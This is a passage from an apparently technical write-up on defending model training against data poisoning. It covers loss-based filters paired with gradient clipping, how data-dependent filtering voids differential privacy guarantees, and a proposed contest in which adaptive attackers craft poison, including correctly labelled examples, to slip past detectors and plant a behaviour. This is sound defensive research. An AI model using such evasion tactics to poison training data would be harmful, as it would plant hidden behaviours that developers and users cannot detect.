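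A developer could use the clipped model only as a detector, delete the examples with the highest loss, and train an ordinary model on the rest. In the digit experiments, that might recover the roughly one percentage point of accuracy lost to clipping. But the filter would also delete unusual, legitimate examples. Du and colleagues point out that their method exploits the same effect that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found to harm under-represented groups.

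The two defences can also fail together. If an attacker designs poison that a clipped model still learns, as Jagielski and colleagues did, the model's loss on it falls, so the filter may keep it. Correctly labelled poison can have a low loss from the start. Multiplying the protection each defence gives separately would therefore overstate their combined protection.

### What a filter does to a guarantee

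A differential privacy guarantee for training covers changes to the data used in training, but an attacker changes the data before filtering. If the filter's decisions depend on the whole dataset, one poisoned example can change which other examples it keeps.

Suppose 1,000 clean examples score between 0.70 and 0.71, and adding one poisoned example moves an automatic threshold from 0.70 to 0.71. The filter then keeps 1,000 more clean examples, so the training set changes by 1,001 examples if the filter also keeps the poisoned one. If ε is 0.1 for one changed example, the general rule for groups gives an ε of about 100 for all 1,001, which is too large to give a useful guarantee. An attacker could also try to make a filter delete useful clean examples, which Koh and colleagues mention but did not test.

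The guarantee still holds if the filter applies a fixed rule to each example separately. Adding one example to the raw data then adds at most one to the filtered data, and ε stays the same. GradSentry would meet this condition with a threshold chosen in advance and a starting model trained on other data, because its score uses only the example and that model. Its automatic threshold does not meet the condition, and neither does any method that clusters examples.

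A proof can also cover a filter based on a model trained on the suspect data. The whole procedure has an ε of at most ε₁ + ε₂ if DP training with ε₁ produces the scoring model, the threshold is fixed, and DP training with ε₂ produces the final model. The δ values add up in the same way. If the final model gets ordinary training instead, no guarantee remains. Du and colleagues state that their detection stage does not protect the data's privacy.

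With voting ensembles, the developer can split the data first and filter each part separately, so one inserted example still affects only one model and one vote. If the filter ran before the split, one inserted example could change what it removes from many parts, and the certificate would no longer hold. Separate filtering, however, leaves the detector fewer examples in which to find a pattern.

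### A contest between attackers and filters

In a useful test, attackers would have the detector's complete code and could choose everything about the poison, including short answers, correctly labelled examples and traits spread over many texts. The defender would have to set the threshold without labels and delete no more than, say, 0.1% of the clean data. Poison should be as rare as in a realistic attack, perhaps 250 documents in a large collection. Independent teams should design the attacks, since a detector's inventors have little reason to look hard for ways around it.

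Researchers would then train a model on whatever passed the filter and measure whether the attack worked. Recall, the share of poisoned examples the filter catches, is a poor measure on its own because a few missed examples may be harmless in one attack and sufficient in another. Researchers would need to run the test with no defence, with only a cap on each example's influence, with only inspection, and with both. In each case, they would look for the smallest number of poisoned examples that still plants the behaviour.

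Suppose an attack needs 250 examples against no defence, 2,500 against the cap alone and 1,000 against the filter alone. If it needs about 10,000 against both, the defences' effects multiply and a developer has good reason to use both. If 2,500 are still enough, the filter adds nothing against an attacker who has adapted to the cap. If instead 250 are enough to get past the filter alone, GradSentry's perfect recall was due to the attacks used in its tests, and developers should not rely on it against anyone who has read the method.
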